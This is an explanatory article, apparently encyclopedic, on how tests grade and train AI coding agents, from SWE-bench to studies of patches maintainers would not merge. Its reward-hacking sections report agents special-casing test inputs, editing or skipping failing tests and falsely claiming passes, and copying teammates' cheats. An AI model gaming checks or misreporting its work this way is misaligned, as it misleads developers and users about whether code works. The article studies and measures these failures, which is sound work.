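# Passing tests and lasting software quality in the training and evaluation of AI coding agents

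## How coding agents are graded when a task ends

An AI coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out software tasks with little supervision. Given an instruction, it reads a project's files, edits some of them, runs commands, and submits the result. The companies that build these agents evaluate their work partly to compare agents and partly to train new ones. They mostly use automated tests, which run once the agent has finished. Tests are fast, cheap and fairly objective, but they cover only part of what programmers want from code. Programmers also want it to work on inputs nobody thought to test, satisfy the people who run the project, and stay maintainable, meaning that others can easily understand, change and extend it later. Since about 2024, researchers have been measuring how often code that passes its tests falls short in these other ways.

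### Patches, pull requests and tests

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change. To change the code, a contributor prepares a patch, which is a set of lines to add and remove. On a hosting site such as GitHub, the contributor submits the patch for review as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and decides whether to accept it, often after a round or two of comments. If the maintainer accepts the patch, they merge it into the project's main code, where all later contributors have to work with it.

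Most projects also have automated tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected answer. A function that adds 20% sales tax might have a test that runs it on 100 and checks that the result is 120. If someone later breaks the function, the test fails and they find out within minutes. But the test checks only that one result, so a function that returned 120 for every price would pass. It also doesn't check whether the function duplicates one elsewhere in the code, or whether other people can understand it.

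### One task from SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests agents on this routine. Its builders collected pull requests that the maintainers of popular Python projects had merged, and paired each with the issue it resolved (an issue is a bug report or request posted on the project's page). They kept only pull requests that also added or changed tests, because those tests can be used to grade other attempts at the same problem. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from twelve projects, and human annotators screened them for clear wording and fair tests. Most of the tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the annotators guessed an experienced engineer would need less than fifteen minutes for 39% of them, and between fifteen minutes and an hour for another 52%.

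OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* includes a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The library has a tool, `TfidfVectorizer`, that converts documents into numbers based on the words in them. One of its methods accepts an argument called `copy`, which is meant to let the caller choose between working on a copy of the data and overwriting the original. A user who read the source code found that the method ignored this argument and always used `copy=False`, and reported the bug under the title "Copy param ignored in TfidfVectorizer".

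The agent receives that report and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the human-written fix, which benchmark builders call the gold patch, or the tests that came with it. From the report alone, an agent might reasonably make the method obey the argument. The maintainers instead kept the behaviour and deprecated the argument, so that anyone who still supplied it would see a warning. Their new test calls the method with `copy` set and expects the warning. It is called a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code, which gives no warning, and passes with the gold patch. The grader also has pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass afterwards, to catch changes that break existing behaviour.

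An automated grader then applies the agent's patch to the old repository and runs both sets of tests. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. Because the grader uses the repository's own tests, evaluators tell the agent not to change the test files, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

An agent that made `copy` work properly would fail this task, because the tests require a warning that the report never mentions. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because of flawed tests, as it explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). In *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, were also broken.

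Even with perfect tests, the grade would reflect only whether the agent's patch works, not its length, style or fit with the surrounding code. Nobody at the project reads the agent's patch, whereas maintainers read the gold patch before merging it.

### How training uses the grade

Developers use the same kind of grade that a benchmark uses for measurement to improve an agent through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the submitted work. The episode-end reward is the score the model receives once the attempt is over.

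Each round of training starts with several attempts at the same task. The model's output is partly random, so the attempts differ. The agent might open the right file at once in one attempt, search unrelated files in another, and misread the report in a third. The attempts run in separate, sealed copies of the repository so they can't interfere with each other. In the configuration from NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, for example, each training step makes 32 attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 512 attempts, or episodes. An agent has at most 200 turns and an hour to finish, and training uses 512 GPUs.

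Then the tests run and each attempt gets a score. In what Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call the standard recipe, an attempt earns 1 if its final patch passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. Put as a formula, with o₁ standing for the result of the first test (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and so on up to oₘ for the last, the reward is

R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

and a single failed test brings the whole product to zero.

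Finally, the training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference is the attempt's advantage. The update to the model makes the words and commands it produced in that attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In GRPO, a common version of this method, the program also rescales the scores within the group. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes developers less dependent on a second model that estimates how well an attempt should go. Xu and colleagues compare each attempt's score with the average of the others.

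In the basic version, the update applies the same advantage to every turn of an episode, which may contain two hundred turns. If an agent took a pointless detour or pasted in a block of code it should have reused, and the tests passed anyway, those choices become more likely along with the good ones. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties of the field, because the signal of success usually comes only after a long run of actions and it is hard to work out which of them deserved the credit. The comparison between attempts also works only if their scores differ. When every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens when every attempt passes, however much the patches differ in quality.

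Partial credit, which scores each patch by the fraction of tests it passes, is a poor fix for groups in which every attempt fails. Most of the tests in a typical task are pass-to-pass tests, so a patch that changes nothing already gets most of the credit, and an agent that attempts the fix risks losing some of it. When Xu and colleagues trained a model this way, its performance soon collapsed. Their own method gives more weight to the tests that few attempts pass. On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained model solved 26.0% of tasks at the first try, the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward solved 34.6%, and the model trained with their method solved 38.3%. Their reward still depends only on test results, so two patches that pass every test get the same score.

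Tests are still a reasonable choice of reward, because their results are hard to dispute and training on them works. Together AI reported that 200 steps of reinforcement learning raised its agent DeepSWE's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42%. The agent received a positive reward only when its submission passed all the tests. Masud and colleagues, who surveyed more than fifty papers on rewards for software tasks, recommend basing the reward for resolving issues mainly on running the code, wherever a repository has tests. They also point out that a program can behave correctly and still be inefficient or hard to understand.

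### The reward for SWE-2

Companies rarely publish the reward they train a commercial agent on. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave the form of one in September 2026. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model that the company trained by reinforcement learning from Kimi K3, an existing model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The reward is

R = S − λC

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it did not, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily that cost counts. SWE-2 has several effort levels, from quick and cheap to slow and thorough, and each has a λ of its own.

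λ sets how much reward an agent loses per unit of cost. With λ at 0.1, each additional unit reduces the reward by 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least ten percentage points. Cognition tuned each λ to the slope of the curve relating the base model's success to its cost near the relevant effort level. A lower λ makes the agent more likely to read another file or run another check before it submits.

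Only S reflects the patch itself, and S comes from what Cognition calls verifiers. The summary of the training data near the top of the post covers them in part of one sentence, which states that earlier checkpoints of SWE-2 (versions of the model saved partway through training) powered a loop that repeatedly hardened the verifiers. This probably means that an earlier version attempted the tasks, its attempts exposed ways to pass without doing the work, and Cognition closed those gaps before training further. Developers call such behaviour reward hacking. The agent earns the reward in a way that defeats its purpose, for instance by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. In July, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) had already described a pipeline for SWE-2's predecessor that ran each task through automated execution tests, dropped tasks from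 which the model would learn little, and hardened the rest against reward hacking.

That sentence doesn't specify whether the verifiers are only tests or also include a written list of criteria or a second model that reads the patch. It also leaves out how Cognition recognised an undeserved pass, how many such passes remained after the hardening, and whether a verifier would ever reject a working patch for being convoluted or repetitive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents Cognition's own benchmark, lists "new types of verifiers" next to unit tests and rubrics, so at Cognition a verifier can be something other than a test. Some rewards do include more than tests, and SWE-2's may be one of them. But because S is either 0 or 1, a verifier that checked quality could affect S only by rejecting a patch. The rewards for two patches that both passed would differ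 only by what the patches cost to produce.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a calendar program crashes when a user adds one year to 29 February 2024. The user's report quotes that date, and the hidden fail-to-pass test happens to use it too. Of four attempted fixes, one corrects the general rule for leap days. Another leaves the rule as it was and adds a line that returns 28 February 2025 whenever the input is 29 February 2024. The other two fail because one doesn't stop the crash and the other stops it but breaks the weekly view.

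Under the all-or-nothing reward, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.5. The clean patch and the hard-coded one both score 1, so each has an advantage of +0.5 and training pushes the model towards both by the same amount.

Suppose we add a cost term like Cognition's, with λ = 0.1. Suppose also that the agent that wrote the clean patch read through the date code and tried several leap years, at a cost of 2, while the other three attempts had a cost of 1 each.

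| Attempt | S | C | R = S − 0.1 × C | Advantage over the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | +0.425 |
| Hard-coded date | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.525 |
| Crash remains | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.475 |
| Weekly view breaks | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.475 |

The tie has gone, and the worse patch has won. Its push is now about a quarter larger than the clean one's. (Cognition subtracts a baseline that takes length into account, in place of the plain average, so its pushes would have other sizes. The rewards of 0.8 and 0.9 would be the same.)

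A cost penalty favours whichever passing patch cost less, regardless of quality. That isn't always the shortcut. An agent can waste a lot of money before it gives up and hard-codes an answer, in which case the penalty favours the clean fix. The penalty is also small compared with the reward for success. At these settings, a passing attempt would score lower than a failing one only if it cost over 10 units more. An invented table can't show how often the shortcut is the cheaper passing patch, which would take data from real agents.

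Adding a second test to the verifier reverses the lesson. Suppose the new test uses 29 February 2028. The hard-coded patch now fails, so its S drops to 0 and its reward to −0.1. The group average falls to 0.125, which gives the clean patch a push of +0.675 and the hard-coded one a push of −0.225.

### Unscored faults and delayed costs

The hard-coded date is an unscored fault, meaning one that somebody could find when the task ends but that the grading does not cover. Somebody could already have written the 2028 test by then, and an attentive reviewer would have caught the trick in seconds.

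Such faults can occur even when an agent isn't trying to trick the grader. For *SWE-Gate*, Li (2026) wrote tests for conditions that reviewers had insisted on in their comments on real pull requests. The paper's 303 repair tasks, drawn from 75 Python repositories, each have one set of tests for whether the repair works and another for whether it meets the reviewers' conditions. Agents running on four language models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these, about a third, broke the conditions. A grader that ran only the functional tests would have passed all 221, though everything needed to run the additional tests was available when the agent submitted its patch.

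Delayed problems are harder to measure because they appear only when someone later works on or uses the code. Suppose an agent has to add a discount rule to an online shop. It could build one shared function for the rule, or save an hour by pasting the rule into each place that needs it. Both versions work and pass every test anyone can think of. But if the agent pastes the rule, whoever changes the prices later has to find every copy, which adds ten minutes to each of the next twenty changes. The extra work cancels out the hour saved by the sixth change and reaches 200 minutes by the twentieth.

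On the day the agent submits, only the hour saved is observable. If saving that hour also meant the attempt used fewer resources, a reward like R = S − λC credits the shortcut for the reduction in C. The reward leaves out the 200 minutes because they come after the episode ends, when C is no longer measured.

The duplication is more than an unscored fault, because the amount of extra work it causes depends on what happens later. A tool can count the copies on day one and a reviewer can complain about them, but neither can observe how much work they will add. If the shop closes after four more changes, the copies will have added 40 minutes of work in total, and the shortcut was the right decision. Two companies could take the identical patch and only one of them regret it. A count of duplicated lines is a forecast of the extra work to come, and somebody has to check it against later changes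 before anyone knows how accurate it is.

The kind of failure does not depend on when the harm arrives. Attackers may take two years to discover a security hole, but it was an unscored fault if an expert reading the patch could have pointed it out on the first day. A single patch can also contain both kinds of failure. The hard-coded date is wrong today, and it also leaves an odd line in the calendar code for the next programmer to puzzle over.

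Unscored faults and delayed effects need different remedies. More tests, stricter rubrics and hardened verifiers can turn unscored faults into scored ones without changing when the grade is given. To account for delayed effects, the grade must either come later or rely on a forecast. Longer episodes do not necessarily help. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), on the model that followed SWE-2 in November, reports stable training on tasks that last from a few minutes to many hours. An episode of many hours could include some of the twenty later changes to the shop, and the effort they took would then count towards the grade. But if the episode is one large task graded at the end, those changes still fall outside it.

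Maintainers also review a patch before later changes have been built on it. They know their project, and many have had to undo similar shortcuts, so their judgment probably predicts trouble better than test results do. Their decision to merge or reject is good evidence about unscored faults, but more indirect evidence about problems that appear later. The same holds for grading rules that maintainers write in advance. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports, from the company's experience with Devin, that models struggle to "anticipate long-term consequences of their changes". The benchmark it introduces has stricter criteria than the previous version for whether a patch is mergeable, meaning good enough for a maintainer to accept without much further work. The grader applies those criteria to the patch as submitted, before anyone has built on it.

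## Patches that pass the tests without solving the problem

A patch is functionally correct if the patched program does what the task asks on every input the task covers, and still does everything it did properly before. A test suite checks only some of those inputs. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, express the relation with sets. Let B(T) be the behaviour that the tests check, B(P) the behaviour that the task description requires, and B(G) the behaviour of the gold patch. For a well-formed task,

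B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

The tests check part of what the task requires. The gold patch does everything the task requires, plus some incidental things it doesn't. A patch that passes is guaranteed to be correct only on B(T), the behaviour the tests check. If it gets some required behaviour wrong that no test covers, the result is a false accept.

False rejects come from tasks that aren't well-formed, like the scikit-learn task whose tests required a warning the task didn't mention. Part of B(T) then lies outside B(P), so a patch that meets every requirement can still fail the tests.

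### A wrong patch accepted and a right one rejected

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a class for points in the plane that refuses imaginary coordinates. A user reported that with automatic evaluation switched off, it refused ordinary coordinates as well. The cause was the function `im`, which should return the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, it returned something that Python treats as true, whatever the number was. The maintainers repaired the check, while an agent called CodeStory bypassed it. Slightly simplified, the two patches are:

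```python
# Maintainers: repair the check
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)

# CodeStory: skip the check when evaluation is off
if evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

CodeStory's patch stops the reported crash and passed the benchmark's tests. But it also lets users create a point with an imaginary coordinate when evaluation is off, which the check was meant to prevent. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) exposed the fault in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* with a test that tries to create such a point and fails unless this raises an error.

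For a false reject, take a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its diagram generator ignored type hints, and the issue asked for them to appear. The test file for the task starts by importing a helper function:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation
```

The maintainers wrote `get_annotation` as part of their fix, and the issue doesn't mention it. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name gets an import error before any tests run, and scores 0.

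### Re-testing accepted patches

SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the maintainers changed in their pull request. Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests on the 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of each agent's patches failed.

They then searched for faults that no existing test covered. They used a tool that gives a language model both the agent's patch and the gold patch and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. Two patches can behave differently without either being wrong if the issue doesn't specify the behaviour, so the researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 right, and could not establish the correct behaviour for the other 51. Half of the 22 wrong patches met the request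 in the issue but broke something else. Wang and colleagues estimate from this that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by around six percentage points. The estimate is probably too low, because it counts none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests. Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the agent's patch and the gold patch behaved differently on those tests. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, was to make curve fitting handle missing data. An agent's patch passed the original test, which had values missing from both x and y. But the patch dropped the missing values from each list separately, so when only x had gaps, the lists had different lengths and the patch raised an error.

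The researchers found 26 weakly tested tasks of this sort among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. On 23 such tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong. These figures cover only weakly tested tasks, so the share of wrong patches among all passing patches could be quite different. The grader's program for reading test logs also misread the names of many tests, and repairing it exposed 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified.

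*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same first author, searched more aggressively for gaps in the tests. A language model wrote subtly faulty variants of each gold patch, and whenever a variant passed the tests, a model wrote a new test to catch it. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

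Some of those rejections are debatable. One issue asked the Django developers to change how their web framework passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, and the gold patch converts it with `str()`. Twenty-five passing patches left the conversion out, so they would fail if someone had set a number as the password. *SWE-ABS* treats all 25 as wrong. But the issue, as summarised in the paper, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a reader could fairly blame the issue rather than the patches.

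Yao and colleagues tried to settle such cases by checking patches against the task description. Their audit agent lists the requirements in the description, reads the patch, and writes tests for any requirement the patch seems to violate. A test is kept only if the gold patch passes it. A reviewer agent, working from the description rather than the gold patch, then removes tests that demand more than the task did. Across five benchmarks and six frontier models, 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) violated a requirement. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one case, the benchmark's tests compared only the lengths of two compressed files, and the model had shortened one by cutting off its end, which made it impossible to decompress.

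The studies behind the 11%, 20% and 34% figures used different agents and benchmarks and put different amounts of effort into searching for faults, so the rise doesn't show that agents are getting worse. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how much the result depends on the model doing the searching, by asking language models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified accepted a patch that behaved differently from the gold patch. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same tests, the figure was 57.8%.

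Rajan also examined training data, where accepting a wrong patch teaches the model something wrong. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model, had trained it on recorded attempts that passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches, excluding any identical to the reference fix, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference on a case described in the issue. A model reviewer judged 60 of those 169 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873) and most of the rest harmless, for example because they only returned results in a different order. In a second public training set, the share of wrong fixes was 5.4%. No human checked the labels, and a second model judged the same cases more harshly. The 6.9% figure becomes 6.4% if it counts only the patches both reviewers judged wrong, and 10.5% if it counts those that either did.

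### Auditing rejected patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mainly concerns false rejects. The company selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details of one implementation, as in the Pylint example. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functionality that the description left out. One SymPy task came from a pull request that fixed three issues, and its tests covered all three, but the task description covered only one. Another 5.1% had other problems.

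OpenAI audited tasks that its model struggled with, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, which would be about 16% of the 500 if every task outside the audit was sound.

An unfair test can also reward a model for remembering the answer, because a model that only solves the problem as described may fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. All the frontier models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the gold patch or exact wording of some tasks, so those tasks had evidently been in their training data.

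### Reward hacking

Most of the wrong patches described so far look like oversights. In reward hacking, the agent instead tries to get a passing grade without working out a solution. It may special-case the test inputs (as in the leap-day example), edit the tests, interfere with the program that computes the score, or look up the solution. One of Rajan's 60 wrong fixes detected the random seeds used by a test and returned answers from a prepared table.

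*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a less elaborate case, in which a change made by Claude Opus 4.5 caused a test to fail. The agent acknowledged this, ran a narrower set of tests that left out the failing one, and declared that the tests had passed.

One way to look for hacking is to hide some tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (2026) uses visible tests that exercise a program's features one at a time and hidden tests that combine them. Every frontier agent scores close to the maximum on the visible tests, but agents still score lower on the hidden ones, and the drop is larger for smaller models. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler.

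*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that an agent whose code passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones hasn't necessarily cheated, since a sincere attempt can have the same result. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that a language model reading the code was very good at spotting unambiguous hacks, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only a little. Hidden tests are more useful for checking whether code works than for detecting cheating.

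### Tests that contradict the instruction

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without anyone having to judge the agent's code. It takes existing tasks and alters the tests so that they contradict the description. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, if the description implies that f(2) is 4, the test requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, to stop and explain if the tests are flawed, and not to modify them. An agent that follows these instructions will fail the tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that the gold patch or an empty patch could still pass.

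GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of one-off tasks built from short programming puzzles. When Claude models cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also special-cased inputs, changed how the program compares values, or made a function return different answers on successive calls.

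Cheating rates depended heavily on the set-up. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the SWE-bench tasks, tightening the prompt reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 hand the task to a human lowered that 54% to 9%, although the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but worsened results on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved the ordinary results and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code that special-cased the tests they read.

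An impossible task can't be passed honestly, so these rates don't measure how often an agent cheats when it could pass honestly. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a post about the code-optimisation benchmark GSO, similarly objects that such tests show whether models exploit bad specifications, not how they handle real challenges. It reports that models also hacked on GSO's realistic tasks.

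Newer models hack impossible tasks somewhat less often. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt warned against it. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% without the warning and 37.5% with it. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models tested exploited flawed specifications, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate.

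The most direct figures on training come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic had another model read a sample of episodes from every step of training and flag attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. In a large family of coding environments, such cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common. In the environments that the new model shared with recent predecessors, roughly 20% to 28% of episodes were flagged, depending on the model, and the new model had the lowest rate.

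The 0.06% is not comparable with Rajan's 6.9%, because Anthropic's classifier looks for stolen answers and wouldn't count a wrong patch that an agent wrote unaided. The low rate also didn't extend to the whole training run. Anthropic audited environments where the model operates a graphical desktop and found that around half either rewarded hacking or left accessible openings for it. It removed those environments from future runs.

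### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code, so when one agent's hack is accepted, others can copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade gaming the test. An agent could instead submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

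Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but were not given the sentence.

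When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An "accepted" label may act as permission, and the cheat shows agents how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. Both probably contribute. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label matters, but most agents still copied the cheat. The label also made warnings less effective. After an honest teammate had pointed out the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied one labelled "accepted".

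Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 of those cases. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had started with an empty record. The gap mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in real teams.

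### What a better test would catch

All of these are faults that went unscored, not problems that developed later, and one more test would have caught many of them. The 7.8% that Wang and colleagues caught first needed no new test, because the repository already had the tests. Special-casing usually fails on the first new input. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes that Rajan's method eventually found in the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, it produced a test that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails.

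Other faults need different remedies. If an agent can edit the tests or reach the scoring program, the remedy is to block that access. If it copied the solution from the internet, the patch may be correct, and no test of the code will show where it came from, so someone has to look at what the agent did. Copying matters a great deal for a benchmark score, but perhaps not at all to a user who just wants the bug fixed. Tests also can't settle the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues left undecided until someone decides what the program should do. On a real project, the maintainers decide this, and they also find functional errors themselves when they review agents' patches.

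Adding tests can also cause more correct patches to be rejected. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests failed on the gold patch. Running every new test on the gold patch screens those out, but it misses tests that require incidental details of the gold patch, such as a function called `get_annotation`. Catching those tests requires a correct patch written another way. *SWE-ABS* describes a version of this check, in which a model loosens any test that rejects a variant judged equivalent to the gold patch.

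A good set of tests may become inadequate as models find new hacks. Anthropic checked its desktop environments for hacks before using them, but the older models it used for the check couldn't find the ones its new model found. Rajan's results with two attackers also suggest this problem. Yao and colleagues conclude that graders should keep writing tests in response to the attempts that come in. Auditing every attempt is expensive, so they also tried auditing a random sample and running the resulting tests on all the other attempts at the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this found 72.4% of the faulty passes at 15.4% of the cost.

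## Whether maintainers would merge patches that pass

A patch is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it without substantial further work. It has to be correct, but maintainers also look at its style, tests and documentation, how well it follows the project's conventions, and its scope, meaning whether it makes the requested change and little else. These standards vary between projects, and the maintainers of a library that thousands of companies depend on may reject a patch that would be fine in a weekend project.

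### Correct but not mergeable

Li gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor wrote a patch that let users leave certain extra fields out of the saved output, but it changed a public format that other people's programs relied on. A reviewer pointed out that this would break those programs and suggested adding an optional parameter, `extras_ser_exclude_if`, instead. The contributor rewrote the patch that way. Both versions would pass a test that checked only the new feature.

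A patch can also be correct but unwanted. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, an open-source project, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code there that solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. SWE-bench can't measure whether a change is wanted, because every task in it comes from a change the maintainers had already decided to make.

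Maintainers care about some things that aren't in the patch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Most of their conditions for spending effort on a pull request concerned the work itself, such as a limited scope, reasons that made sense for the project, and checking beyond the automated tests. But they also wanted a contributor who answers comments and someone who would take responsibility for the code after the merge, and a patch submitted by an agent in a benchmark has neither.

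A merge also doesn't prove that a patch is correct. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines performance fixes written by agents and by people. For most of the merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix made anything faster.

### METR's first review

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, published an early measurement of the difference in its *Research Update* from August 2025. Its researchers took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Human maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests.

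The agent's patches passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 patches, excluding attempts in which the agent had found the human fix on GitHub. They asked whether each patch could go into the project as it was. None could, including the four that had passed the tests. The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
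|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lacking adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality | 64% | 50% |

Linting is an automatic check for style and common mistakes. The percentages in the last column are not very reliable because they are based on only four patches, so a single patch accounts for 25%. Except in the first row, the problems were about as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed. Every patch had at least three of the five problems.

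One of the agent's attempts shows why tests miss some of this. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. The agent's code counts the characters by adding 1 to the length of a list, then checks whether the count is zero. The count is always at least 1, so the line after the check never runs and no test can fail because of it. Anyone who reads the function later still has to work out that the line does nothing.

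METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each patch mergeable. The average was 42 minutes over all 15 patches, and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, with a minimum of 15 minutes. The patches that passed therefore still needed about a third of the time that the original work had taken. That is substantial work, but it also means the agent had done much of the job. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing the patches with the human versions, which none of them had written.

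This was a small study of one model in a basic set-up, and METR's staff do not decide what goes into stdlib or Hypothesis. Both projects are also unusually strict about documentation and tests. METR's second study addressed some of these weaknesses.

### The study with maintainers

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. Two of them work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches were attempts to resolve 95 issues, or 19% of those in SWE-bench Verified. They came from existing runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the original version), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

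The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood when the issue was open. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason for not accepting it. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

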